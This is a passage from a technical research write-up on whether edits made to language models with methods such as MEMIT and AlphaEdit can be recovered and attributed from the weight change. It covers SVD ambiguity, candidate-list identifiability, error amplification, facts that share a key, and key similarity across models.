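The terms in the singular value decomposition (SVD) of ΔW C cannot in general be read as individual edits. The SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, ordered by size, whose left vectors are perpendicular to each other, as are their right vectors. This is only one of many ways to factorise the matrix, and the rule that defines it is unrelated to how the editor chose the facts. Subject keys need not be perpendicular, so in general they cannot all be singular vectors.

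Even when the keys are perpendicular, the right singular vectors of ΔW can differ from them. In the two-edit example, suppose r₁ and r₂ have the same length and are not quite perpendicular. The right singular vectors are then exactly (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, however small the inner product of the residuals, so each mixes both keys equally. If the residuals are exactly perpendicular, the two singular values coincide, and any perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane of e₁ and e₂ can serve as the right singular vectors.

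Singular vectors come closer to single edits when the edits differ in strength. If r₁ is twice as long as r₂ and the cosine between them is 0.2, the first right singular vector is about 0.99e₁ + 0.13e₂. A singular vector can therefore nearly isolate an unusually strong edit, but an investigator would need other evidence to know that it had.

*W2T* (2026) uses the SVD to put LoRA updates in a standard form, which works because every factorisation of the same update has the same SVD. This form is useful for comparing updates, but it does not recover the original factors. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that single components of a LoRA update are meaningful only if training favours one factorisation, and proposes a training method that does. MEMIT's closed-form solution does not favour any one factorisation.

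The right singular vectors of ΔW span the space of the vectors C⁻¹kᵢ rather than that of the keys kᵢ, so an investigator has to multiply them by C before comparing them with anything the model computes.

### What the weight change does determine

If the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too, the investigator can read the number of edits off the rank of ΔW. The rows of ΔW C then span the same space as the keys, which Sun and colleagues prove for MEMIT. The columns of ΔW span the same space as the residuals. Mixing by T changes the vectors but not the spaces they span. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) similarly proves that every choice of LoRA factors gives the same projections onto the two spaces.

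An investigator can also compute ΔWk for any key k, which gives the change in the edited layer's output for any subject they suspect was edited.

For AlphaEdit, ΔW contains less information about the keys. The formula includes them only after the projection P, so ΔW determines the span of PK. Sun and colleagues show that, for any given residuals, two sets of keys with the same projection give the same weight change. Knowing the residuals R would not recover the part of a key that P removes.

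The span of the keys is still a strong clue to which subjects were edited. With 100 edits in GPT-J, the span has 100 of 16,384 dimensions, and a random vector would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it. Keys of real names are not random, so the keys of unedited subjects can have a higher cosine than that.

### How a list of candidates removes the ambiguity

Ruling out the mixed keys requires extra knowledge. Research on gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from the gradients that a model's users share, faces the same problem. The gradient of a layer's weights for a batch is a sum of products, one per input, just like ΔW C. *SPEAR* (2024) starts from an arbitrary factorisation, the SVD, and proves that one unknown invertible matrix separates it from the true inputs. It finds this matrix using the ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero. About half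 the entries in one of the true factors are therefore zero, while mixtures of its columns have far fewer zeros. The method reconstructs batches of up to about 25 images exactly, but the computation required grows exponentially with the batch size.

Subject keys in GPT-J have no such pattern, since its activation function is smooth and rarely gives exact zeros. But the keys must still come from names. A vector halfway between two people's keys is a valid input to MEMIT's formula, but the model probably doesn't compute that vector for any name. An investigator can therefore list candidate names, compute each one's key with the original model, and allow only those keys.

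Suppose the list contains all the edited subjects, and some other choice of N candidates, with keys K′, also explains ΔW. The rows of ΔW C would then be combinations of the keys in K′. Since the rows span N dimensions and N keys cannot span more, every key in K′ must lie in the span of the true keys. The edits are therefore identifiable under two conditions:

- The keys of the edited subjects are linearly independent, and so are the residuals.
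- No other candidate's key lies in the span of the edited keys.

Once the investigator knows K, they can compute B = ΔW C K(KᵀK)⁻¹ and then the residuals R = B(I + G). Knowing K removes the N² free numbers, including the scale, because the original model fixes the length of each key. The attack by Sun and colleagues relies on these conditions when it tests which candidates lie in the span.

Signal processing has a general theory of this situation, in which several measured signals are mixtures of the same few entries from a known dictionary. Here the dictionary is the candidate list and the signals are the rows of ΔW C. Davies and Eldar (2010), in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery*, give a condition under which the entries are unique for every possible mixture of a given rank:

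N < (s − 1 + q)/2,

where q is the rank of the measurements and s, the spark, is the smallest number of dictionary entries that are linearly dependent. If q = N, this says that any N + 1 candidates must have independent keys. It is stricter than the two conditions above because it covers all batches of N subjects from the list at once, while an investigator needs uniqueness only for the batch at hand.

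Cohen and Gillis state a slightly weaker condition for matrices, that any N dictionary entries are linearly independent, but this is not enough to determine the edits. For N = 2, three candidate keys in one plane satisfy the condition if no two are parallel. Any two of them span the plane, so the same ΔW could have come from edits to any pair.

When the rank is full, the test takes little computation, because the span is computed once and each candidate is then checked separately. *Subspace Methods for Joint Sparse Recovery* (2010) traces this approach to MUSIC, a method for locating signal sources with an array of sensors. *DAGER* (2024) applies the same check to text. It tests which tokens from a language model's vocabulary have embeddings in the span of a shared gradient, builds them up into sequences, and recovers batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. It relies on wrong candidates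 failing the check because a random vector almost surely lies outside a lower-dimensional space. This argument is weaker for subject keys, because some candidates' resemblance to the edited subjects is not random.

If an unedited subject has the same key as an edited one, an edit to either explains ΔW equally well. Hu and colleagues found that the whitened keys of some pairs of different people have a cosine above 0.95. When an unedited key has a cosine of 0.95 with an edited one, at most 31% of its length lies outside the span of the edited keys. In exact arithmetic this is enough to reject the unedited subject, but it leaves less room for error.

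Checking candidates against edited subjects one pair at a time can miss an unedited candidate whose key lies in the span of the edited keys. For example, if 100 edited keys are all perpendicular to each other and an unedited candidate's key has a cosine of only 0.1 with each, the squared cosines add up to 1, so the candidate's key lies entirely inside the span.

The list also has to be complete. If one edited subject is missing, the others still pass the test, but the missing subject's key could be any vector in the span that is independent of the known keys. Different choices of that key shift different amounts of the missing edit's contribution into the other edits without changing ΔW, so all the recovered residuals are uncertain.

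### When the rank is lower than the number of edits

The rank of ΔW can fall below N because the keys are dependent or because the residuals are. The consequences differ.

When the keys are linearly dependent, ΔW does not determine the individual residuals. If some combination of the keys with weights c₁, …, c_N equals zero, adding c₁u to the first residual, c₂u to the second and so on leaves ΔW unchanged for any vector u. In GPT-J, each such dependency leaves 4,096 numbers undetermined, even when the investigator knows every subject. In the simplest case, two keys are identical, as when a batch contains two facts about one subject, and ΔW determines only the sum of their residuals, r₁ + r₂.

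Dependent residuals hide the subjects. Return to the keys e₁ and e₂, and suppose both edits have the same residual r. Then

ΔW = ½ r(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ,

which has rank one. The span of its rows is the line through e₁ + e₂, and neither edited key lies on it. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with that line, while an unedited subject whose key happened to be (e₁ + e₂)/√2 would fit perfectly. A single edit to that subject, with residual √2 r, would in fact give the same ΔW. With 100 perpendicular keys of equal length and one shared residual, each edited key has a cosine of only 0.1 with the line.

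The residuals could be nearly dependent when an editor gives many subjects the same new object, for instance by replacing the names of many employers with one neutral phrase, because each target value then has to make the model produce the same words. Sun and colleagues consider exact dependence almost impossible unless N approaches the dimensions of the keys or residuals, because different combinations of prompt and subject practically never give the same vectors. That seems right for exact equality, but nearly parallel residuals make some singular values very small, and noise can then hide them.

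A candidate list can still determine the edits in principle. At rank one, Davies and Eldar's condition becomes N < s/2, which requires any 2N candidates to have independent keys. But the search is much harder because the investigator can no longer test candidates separately. Davies and Eldar reduce the problem to trying all subsets of N − q candidates. For ten edits with parallel residuals and a list of 2,000 names, that means about 10²⁴ subsets of nine. Faster methods select one candidate at a time, but they are guaranteed to find the right ones only at full rank.

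Very large batches lose rank for a simpler reason, which is that the rank cannot exceed 4,096 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts in one batch, so the rows of ΔW C covered only part of the span of the keys. If every set of 16,384 candidates had linearly independent keys, the uniqueness condition would allow up to 10,239 edits at rank 4,096. The batch would fall just within that limit, but the search would run over subsets of 5,904 names.

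### How overlap amplifies errors

Nearly dependent keys satisfy the conditions for uniqueness, but they make the recovered factors sensitive to small errors. For two unit-length keys with cosine ρ, the singular values of K are √(1 + ρ) and √(1 − ρ), and recovering B from ΔW C means dividing by these values. The sum b₁ + b₂ depends on the larger value and stays accurate, while an error in the difference b₁ − b₂ can grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99 the smaller singular value is 0.1, so the error can grow tenfold. This error enters b₁ and b₂ with opposite signs, which shifts part of one edit's contribution to the other.

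The effect on the residuals also depends on g, the whitened squared length of each key, because R = B(I + G). Assuming the keys are known exactly, the table gives the largest error in (b₁ − b₂)/√2 or (r₁ − r₂)/√2 that an error of size 1 in the whitened weight change ΔW C^(1/2) can cause.

| ρ | Error in B, g = 1 | Error in R, g = 1 | Error in R, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
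| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

The error in the residuals depends on g(1 − ρ), which also determines how much of the difference between two edits MEMIT delivers. The error is smallest when this quantity equals 1. It is somewhat larger with g = 10 and no overlap, because a long key needs only a small weight change to deliver its residual, and noise obscures small changes more easily.

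Rounding is one source of such errors. A model stored in the common 16-bit bfloat16 format keeps about eight binary digits of each weight, so a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight is lost. Rounding errors also have no low-rank structure, and they usually give the measured ΔW far more non-zero singular values than there were edits. The investigator has to ignore singular values below a chosen threshold, as *DAGER* does for gradients, and may then miss an edit whose singular value is also below it.

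Errors in the estimate C′ of C tilt the recovered span, because the rows of ΔW C′ span the vectors C′C⁻¹kᵢ instead of the keys kᵢ. Sun and colleagues prove that their test is still guaranteed to find the right subjects if C′ is close enough to C. Their bound depends on the gap in angle between the edited candidate farthest from the true span and the unedited candidate nearest to it. The span must tilt by less than half that gap, so if the gap is 10 degrees, the tilt must be under 5. The bound allows the least error in C′ when the edited keys lie in directions that are rare in ordinary text, where C is small and C⁻¹ magnifies errors. If only the constant λ is wrong, the span does not change, but the investigator gets the wrong G and therefore the wrong residuals.

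The unknown prompt may matter more, because it changes the keys. An investigator who puts different text before a subject's name than the editor did gets a slightly different key. If two subjects' keys have length one and a cosine of 0.99, they are only 0.14 apart. If the investigator's key for one of these subjects also has a cosine of 0.99 with the editor's key, the error is as large as the difference between the two subjects.

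Indirect evidence suggests that such shifts matter. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, used MEMIT to write 200 CounterFact facts into Llama-2-7B. The model gave the new answer in 98.5% of cases with no text added before the prompt, in 84.2% with five added tokens, and in 77.4% with fifty. Part of this drop may come from later layers, which also process the added text, so the figures do not measure the change in the keys directly.

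Dai and colleagues' own method trains the residuals so that subjects with similar keys get similar residuals. This makes large batches more reliable, but it should make attribution harder. If two residuals of equal length have a cosine of 0.99 instead of 0, the difference between them is a tenth as large, but the noise in estimating it stays the same.

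## Several edits to the same subject

When a person changes jobs and moves to another city, an editor has to change at least two facts about them. MEMIT usually gives such facts the same key. Edits that share a key combine into a single rank-one change to the weights, from which nobody can recover the individual requests or how many there were.

### Why the keys coincide

Text after a name cannot affect the name's key, so the prompts "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" give the same key for "John Smith" in every layer.

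In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia measured the average Euclidean distance between all pairs of keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For 100 sentences with the same subject but different relations, such as "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama", the distance was 0.0. When every sentence had a different person as its subject, it was 25.8.

Keys do differ when the relation comes before the name. With the template "The name of the [relation] of John Smith is", the average distance between keys was 10.5, compared with 26.2 for different people. If all keys have about the same length and those of different people are roughly perpendicular, a distance of 10.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.84.

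Direct measurements give similar values. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) phrased the same fact as a statement, a question and an instruction. The keys for these phrasings had average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and above 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues also found highly similar keys when they put the names of ten well-known people into ten templates, nearly all with relation words such as "the mother tongue of" before the name. These comparisons use raw keys, and whitening can change the similarities.

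The effect of words before the name also depends on how the editor computes the key. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that averages over random prefixes, each followed by the subject alone. If the editor uses the same prefixes each time, all facts about a subject have the same key, whatever their wording. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which the prompt follows the prefixes, so relation words before the name affect the key. The distance of 10.5 fits the second formula.

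### What identical keys leave in the weight change

Suppose n facts share the key k. Write g for kᵀC⁻¹k and s for the sum of the residuals, r₁ + … + rₙ. Every column of K is k, so RKᵀ = skᵀ and KKᵀ = n kkᵀ. MEMIT's formula becomes

ΔW = s kᵀ(C + n kkᵀ)⁻¹ = s kᵀC⁻¹/(1 + ng).

This matrix has rank one for two facts and for a hundred. The individual residuals enter only through their sum.

An investigator also cannot recover the number of facts, n. Someone who knows k and C can compute the vector q = ΔWk/g, which equals s/(1 + ng), but every n is compatible with the same q, given a suitable s. The table shows what the same q would imply for different values of n when g = 10.

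| Assumed number of facts | Sum of residuals | Mean residual | Share of each residual delivered at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 q | 11 q | 0.909 |
| 2 | 21 q | 10.5 q | 0.476 |
| 10 | 101 q | 10.1 q | 0.099 |
| 100 | 1,001 q | 10.01 q | 0.010 |

The implied sum varies almost a hundredfold, but the implied mean stays within about 10%. The investigator can therefore estimate the average request about the subject. A single edit with residual 11q would explain the weights just as well as a hundred edits with that average.

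EMMET and AlphaEdit lose the same information. Exact EMMET has no solution when the keys are identical. The version that adds 0.1 to the diagonal of G gives the formula above, but with 0.1 + ng in the denominator. AlphaEdit uses P in place of C⁻¹.

Sun and colleagues use the rank of ΔW as the number of edits, assuming that different prompts almost never give the same key. This assumption fails for the 100 prompts about John Smith, which all had different relations but whose keys were a distance of 0.0 apart. The rank for that batch would be 1, not 100. In general, the rank equals the number of distinct subjects if their keys are linearly independent and so are their summed residuals.

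This problem probably had little effect on the tests by Sun and colleagues, which used batches of up to 100 facts. CounterFact has only 1,528 more records than subjects, so a random batch of 100 records has about a 3% chance of containing two facts about the same subject. A random batch of 10,000 would contain roughly 300 such pairs.

Other subjects in the batch remain identifiable. Let K now contain one column per distinct subject, and let b be a subject's column in B = ΔW C K(KᵀK)⁻¹. If the batch has n facts about that subject, with key k, their mean residual is

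ΔWk + b/n.

This expression does not contain the numbers of facts about the other subjects. An investigator with the right list of subjects can therefore recover the residual of a subject that has only one edit, even if another subject in the batch has fifty.

Editing several layers adds little evidence about n. The facts share a key in every layer, so n affects only how much of the mean residual each layer delivers. When g = 10 in every layer, that share is 91% for one fact and 99.9% for a hundred. If GPT-J's layers passed their additions on unchanged, the second edited layer would respond 1.8% more strongly than the first for one fact and equally strongly for a hundred. Real layers probably alter the additions by more than this difference.

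The editor's records can still be used to divide ΔW into n components, each equal to rᵢkᵀC⁻¹/(1 + ng). But all the components have the same address vector, so any input that activates one activates the others equally. The layer adds the same mixture at "Smith" whether the question is about John Smith's father or his employer. Only later layers, which also process the relation, can turn that mixture into different answers.

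The same mixture also affects answers to questions about John Smith that nobody meant to edit, so a changed answer about his nationality may come from an edit to his employer. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts related to an edit. On average, editing caused the model to lose the correct answer for 65% of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. These facts can include others about the edited subject, but the figure does not separate the effect of a shared key from other damage.

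### One hundred facts about John Smith

Dong and colleagues also tested how identical keys affect editing. They collected 100 Wikidata relations that apply to people and chose one object for each. One batch attached all 100 facts to John Smith, while the other attached the same relations and objects to 100 different people.

They compared MEMIT with PMET, a variant that also takes attention outputs into account, and with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. The table gives the success rate on the edited sentences, first for John Smith and then for the 100 different people.

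| Model | MEMIT | PMET | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.23 |
| GPT-J | 0.27 / 1.00 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.38 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.31 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.23 |

MEMIT wrote almost every fact when the subjects differed, but at most 38% when they were the same. Fine-tuning did slightly worse with a shared subject on Llama-3-8B and slightly better on the other models. Fine-tuning does not assign each fact a fixed key at the subject's last token, so it can probably use the relation words that follow. PMET's success rate fell by about half on three models but did not fall on GPT-J, where it was already low with different subjects.

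MEMIT's remaining success may overstate how much of each fact it wrote, because the unedited models might already give some of the requested answers. Dong and colleagues list no scores for the unedited models, but in a related test by Liu, Si and colleagues, unedited models scored 22% and 26%.

MEMIT's success rate fell sharply when it edited only two facts about John Smith at once, and dropped below 50% with ten. When the facts were about different subjects, increasing the batch size up to 100 made almost no difference.

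The algebra predicts this kind of decline because the layer delivers roughly the mean of the residuals, which preserves more of each request when the residuals align more closely. Liu, Si and colleagues measured the gradients that different relations of one subject produce when an editor optimises the target value. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cosines between these gradients averaged 0.04 to 0.08, so the relations pull the target in nearly perpendicular directions.

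If the finished residuals had equal lengths and pairwise cosines of 0.06, their mean would extend 53% of the requested distance in each residual's direction for two facts, 15% for ten, and 7% for a hundred. This estimate is rough because a finished residual results from many gradient steps and success does not rise in proportion to distance.

Averaging would also explain why MEMIT disturbed unrelated facts less in the John Smith batch. MEMIT left 98% to 100% of answers to unrelated questions unchanged in that batch, compared with 82% to 93% in the batch with different subjects. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the low success of the edits, which implies that the edits changed the model little. With the same cosines, the mean of 100 residuals would be about a quarter as long as a single residual.

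### Averaging in a batch, overwriting in a sequence

Duan and colleagues studied the same problem with fewer facts per subject. CounterFact has at most four records for any subject, so they built the S²RKE benchmark, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects and at least three for each. In tests on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, the locate-then-edit methods ROME, MEMIT and PMET lost much of their performance when all edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods lost little, although they generally performed worse to begin with.

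Another experiment used MEMIT to write just two facts into GPT-J and compared the cosine similarity of their keys with how often the first edit succeeded, meaning that the model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the old one. When the two facts shared a subject, the cosine similarity was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. This held whether MEMIT wrote the facts together or one after the other.

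Duan and colleagues call the effect "related knowledge perturbation" and attribute it to later edits interfering with earlier ones. That explanation fits sequential editing, where a second edit with nearly the same key almost entirely replaces the first.

The order of the two facts in a batch does not matter, because swapping them leaves the formula unchanged. Both residuals get equal weight, so the loss comes from averaging them.

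For attribution, the two cases differ only if the investigator has evidence beyond the final weights. In the sequence, a copy of the model saved between the two edits would separate them completely. Without that copy, the investigator again has a rank-one matrix with the row direction kᵀC⁻¹, whose column could come from one edit, a batch or a sequence.

### Facts whose keys differ slightly

When relation words come before the name, the keys are no longer identical, and ΔW can in principle determine each residual. The investigator must then know the wording as well as the subject, because the wording makes the keys differ.

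Dong and colleagues tested whether such differences help editing. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they compared batches with average key distances of about 0, 10 and 25, measured in the last edited layer. MEMIT failed more often as the distance decreased. They varied the distance by changing the sentence template or the subjects, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance. They also measured distance between raw keys rather than whitened ones.

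A result by Huang and colleagues shows why small distances cause trouble. For two edits that both hold exactly, it reduces to

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖W + ΔW‖ ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

where ‖W + ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which the edited matrix stretches any vector. At a key distance of 10.5, the same difference between targets requires 2.5 times as much stretching as at 26.2. At a distance of zero, the targets must be equal. MEMIT avoids extreme stretching by delivering less of the difference, which is the part an investigator needs to tell the edits apart.

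In tests on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that moderately close keys were associated with more successful updates of related facts, while very close keys could be associated with fewer when the targets differed. They treat this as a correlation because they did not manipulate the keys.

### When every edit succeeds but none can be separated

The experiments on shared subjects measure whether the edited model gives the requested answers. They do not divide ΔW among the edits or recover the residuals, so only the algebra connects their results to attribution. Success is also an unreliable guide to attribution, because two edits with the same key and nearly the same residual can both succeed even though they cannot be separated from the weights.

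Joint editing, the remedy that Dong and colleagues proposed and Liu, Si and colleagues examined, optimises one target value for all of a subject's facts. On S²RKE, it reached a success rate of 99.2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the test used the same kind of sentence as the edit. But it computes only one residual per subject, so even the editor's records contain no separate residual for each fact.

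The joint target was fragile. Liu, Si and colleagues added random noise to the optimised value and measured how much they could add before the model stopped reliably giving the right object. For single facts, the average limit was 92.9 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For several facts about one subject, it fell to 23.3 and 1.7. They attribute the fall to the nearly perpendicular gradients, which leave few values that satisfy all the facts at once.

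Rephrasing a request as an instruction can shift the layer's response by more than this limit. The average shift was 26.1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.6 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the questions were phrased as instructions, joint editing succeeded in only about 75% of cases on both models.

Liu, Si and colleagues attribute much of the shift to the covariance matrix C, because C⁻¹ magnifies differences between keys in rare directions. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4 and 2.2. Their mathematical argument for this is weaker than the measurements. If δ is the difference between the keys of two phrasings, the shift equals R(I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹δ. The argument assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, which would make the shift itself close to zero.

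The narrow margin also means that a wrong answer about a jointly edited subject may come from an edit to another person that would have been harmless if the subject had only one edited fact. Cross-talk from the other person's edit adds a vector to the response at this subject, just as the noise did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a random vector of length 50 would be well within the average limit for a single fact but more than twice the limit for a joint edit.

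## How similar the keys of different subjects are

Two facts about one person usually share a key. Published measurements seem to disagree about how often different subjects have similar keys, but the studies used different measures and examined different layers, and some report averages while others report extreme cases. Hu and colleagues found nearly identical keys for some pairs of people. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports unrelated text whose keys were close to those of test subjects. Liu, Si and colleagues report that the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular on average.

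### Ways to compare two keys

Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of the keys, while the raw cosine depends only on direction. For keys of length one the two measures are equivalent, because the squared distance equals 2(1 − cosine), as Huang and colleagues point out. For keys of other lengths, the distance alone does not show how similar their directions are. *MEMIT-Merge* reports an average distance of 25.8 between the keys of different people in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Two keys that far apart would be perpendicular if each had a length of about 18, but would have a cosine of 0.5 if each had a length of about 26.

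The whitened product kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ is the entry of the overlap matrix G for the two edits. Dividing it by the whitened lengths of both keys gives the whitened cosine ρ. The asymmetric version from Hu and colleagues, p(i, j), divides the product by kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ instead and can exceed 1. Multiplying p(i, j) by p(j, i) gives the squared whitened cosine, ρ².

These measures can rank the same pairs differently. The table uses the earlier example, in which keys have two entries and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. It compares the key (10, 5) with four others.

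| Other key | Euclidean distance | Raw cosine | Whitened product | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| (20, 2) | 10.4 | 0.93 | 12.0 | 0.83 |
| (−2, 5) | 12.0 | 0.08 | 24.8 | 0.97 |
| (−30, 10) | 40.3 | −0.71 | 47.0 | 0.88 |

The key closest to (10, 5) is different under each measure. For the last key, p is 1.81 in one order and 0.43 in the other.

The raw cosine directly determines cross-talk only when an editor replaces C with the identity matrix, as Liu, Si and colleagues do in their own method.

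### Whitened similarity in eleven models

Hu and colleagues used eleven models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama-2, GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 128 records at random from the CounterFact facts that all eleven models completed correctly, and computed p for the subject keys of every pair of records in every layer.

In every layer they examined, the values had a sharp peak at zero and long tails. They compared models by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. They interpret a higher kurtosis as less overlap. By this measure, overlap increases from early to late layers. It decreases with model size within each family, but the Llama-2 models had a lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models.

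Kurtosis is a doubtful measure of overlap because a few nearly identical keys can raise it sharply. In layer 0 of GPT-J (the first layer), 14 of the 16,256 off-diagonal values of p were 1.00, and the next largest was 0.13. If the remaining values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the kurtosis would be about 540. Without those 14 values, the kurtosis would be 3, even though the worst overlaps would be gone.

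Moderate similarities in layer 0 were rarer in larger models. The twentieth-largest value of p was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J, although GPT-J also differs from GPT-2 in its architecture. The trend across layers is less certain, because a lower kurtosis in later layers could mean either more moderate overlap or fewer nearly identical keys.

Hu and colleagues also compared whitened and raw angles in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The whitened angles clustered around 90 degrees, but the raw angles did not. They conclude that the models tend to store different facts in perpendicular directions.

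Whitening produces much of this pattern regardless of what a model stores, because it makes ordinary keys vary equally in all directions. In Llama-3-8B, where a key has 14,336 entries, the typical whitened cosine between a fixed key and ordinary keys of similar length is about 0.008, which is an angle of 89.5 degrees. The peak at 90 degrees is therefore weak evidence about how models arrange facts. The tails are more informative because they contain the pairs that are much closer than this baseline.

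### Names with the same ending

A few pairs have the highest values in layer 0. The table gives their whitened cosines, calculated from the two values of p that Hu and colleagues list for each pair.

| Pair of subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud, Pierre Trabaud | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
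| Croatia, Independent State of Croatia | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Afghanistan, Kingdom of Afghanistan | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

A seventh pair with p = 1.00 consists of two facts about the University of Washington, which naturally have the same key.

A single value of p can overstate how close two keys are. In GPT-2 Medium, p was 0.94 for Internet Explorer 5 and Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 in one order. In the other order, it was not among the top twenty values, so it was at most 0.53. The whitened cosine is therefore at most about 0.71.

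Hu and colleagues attribute the close pairs to related content. For example, both Vladimirs are native speakers of Russian. But the names in every pair also end in the same letters or digits, and the editor takes the key at the last token, which may be only part of a word. *SUIT* (2025) gives the example of "Chrome", whose key comes from the token "rome".

The architecture of GPT-J makes shared endings the more likely explanation. In each layer of GPT-J, attention and the MLP receive the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the embedding of the current token, which contains no information about position or earlier words. Any two names with the same last token therefore have exactly the same key in layer 0. In GPT-2, a layer's attention runs before its MLP, so some information from earlier tokens reaches the MLP even in layer 0.

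The spelling of the paired names and the values of 1.00 suggest that the names share a last token, and the next pairs on GPT-J's list support this. They are Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000, at 0.13, and the video game Final Fantasy X with the Honda CBX motorcycle, at 0.12. The subjects in each pair have little in common except how their names end. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2012, which are closely related, had a p of 0.71 in GPT-2 Small but at most 0.07 in GPT-J.

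The sudden drop from 1.00 to 0.13 in GPT-J also fits this explanation. Hu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that larger models make finer distinctions. But in the GPT-2 family, five of the six pairs in the table were more similar in the largest model than in the smallest.

Layer 0 of GPT-J is another exception to Sun and colleagues' assumption that different prompts almost never give the same key. Edits to the two Vladimirs at that layer would be as hard to separate as two facts about one of them. MEMIT starts editing GPT-J at layer 3, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name, so the perfect matches should have weakened by then. The list of closest pairs covers only layer 0 and does not show by how much.

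### Close matches in ordinary text

Yan and colleagues looked for close keys in layer 5 of Llama-2, a layer that editors change. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each CounterFact subject, they excluded text containing the subject's own token and kept the ten positions with the largest whitened products.

They report that a "large portion" of these matches scored above 2,500. The table shows the best match for five subjects. The last column is a rough conversion to a whitened cosine, not a measurement from the study.

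| Subject | End of the matching text | Whitened product | Rough cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmitt Smith | Tom Glavine | 8,469.9 | 0.77 |
| East China Normal University | Gongxian County | 6,798.2 | 0.62 |
| Michael Jordan | Kobe | 3,898.8 | 0.35 |
| BMW Z3 | The Toyota Celica | 3,570.2 | 0.32 |
| Pasquale Di Sabatino | Giovanni Costanzio Caracciolo | 2,190.6 | 0.20 |

The conversion assumes that C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. A key's whitened squared length then averages 11,008, the number of entries in a Llama-2-7B key. Dividing the product by 11,008 gives the cosine if both keys have this squared length. If they are longer, the cosine is lower.

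On these assumptions, most matches in the table are far less similar than the closest pairs in layer 0, but still well above chance. If products with random text followed a normal distribution, the largest of 80 million would be around 590.

The products themselves are not comparable across studies. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured the product of two keys of the same subject in ROME. In Llama-2-7B it averaged 2.63, about a thousandth of the threshold of 2,500. Two keys of the same subject should normally be at least as similar as keys of unrelated subjects, so the two studies must have used different scales, probably because ROME's code rescales C⁻¹k to length one.

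Some subjects with matching keys are the same kind of thing but do not share an ending. Michael Jordan matches "Kobe", another basketball player, and the BMW Z3 matches the Toyota Celica, another car. By layer 5, the key evidently contains some information about what kind of thing the name refers to.

Yan and colleagues describe the first of these matches as an overlap between Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. However, the matching text stops at "Kobe", while an editor would take Bryant's key at the last token of "Bryant". The result therefore does not show that the two players' subject keys are close. An edit to Jordan could still affect sentences about Bryant, because later tokens use information from "Kobe".

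The same subject can also have quite different keys. Yan and colleagues asked a language model for ten alternative names for each subject and measured p between the original and alternative keys. They found that p was generally below 0.4 and sometimes no higher than for random keys. When the original name followed 512 tokens of unrelated context, p ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The key for an alternative name can therefore be farther from the edited key than the key for some unrelated text is.

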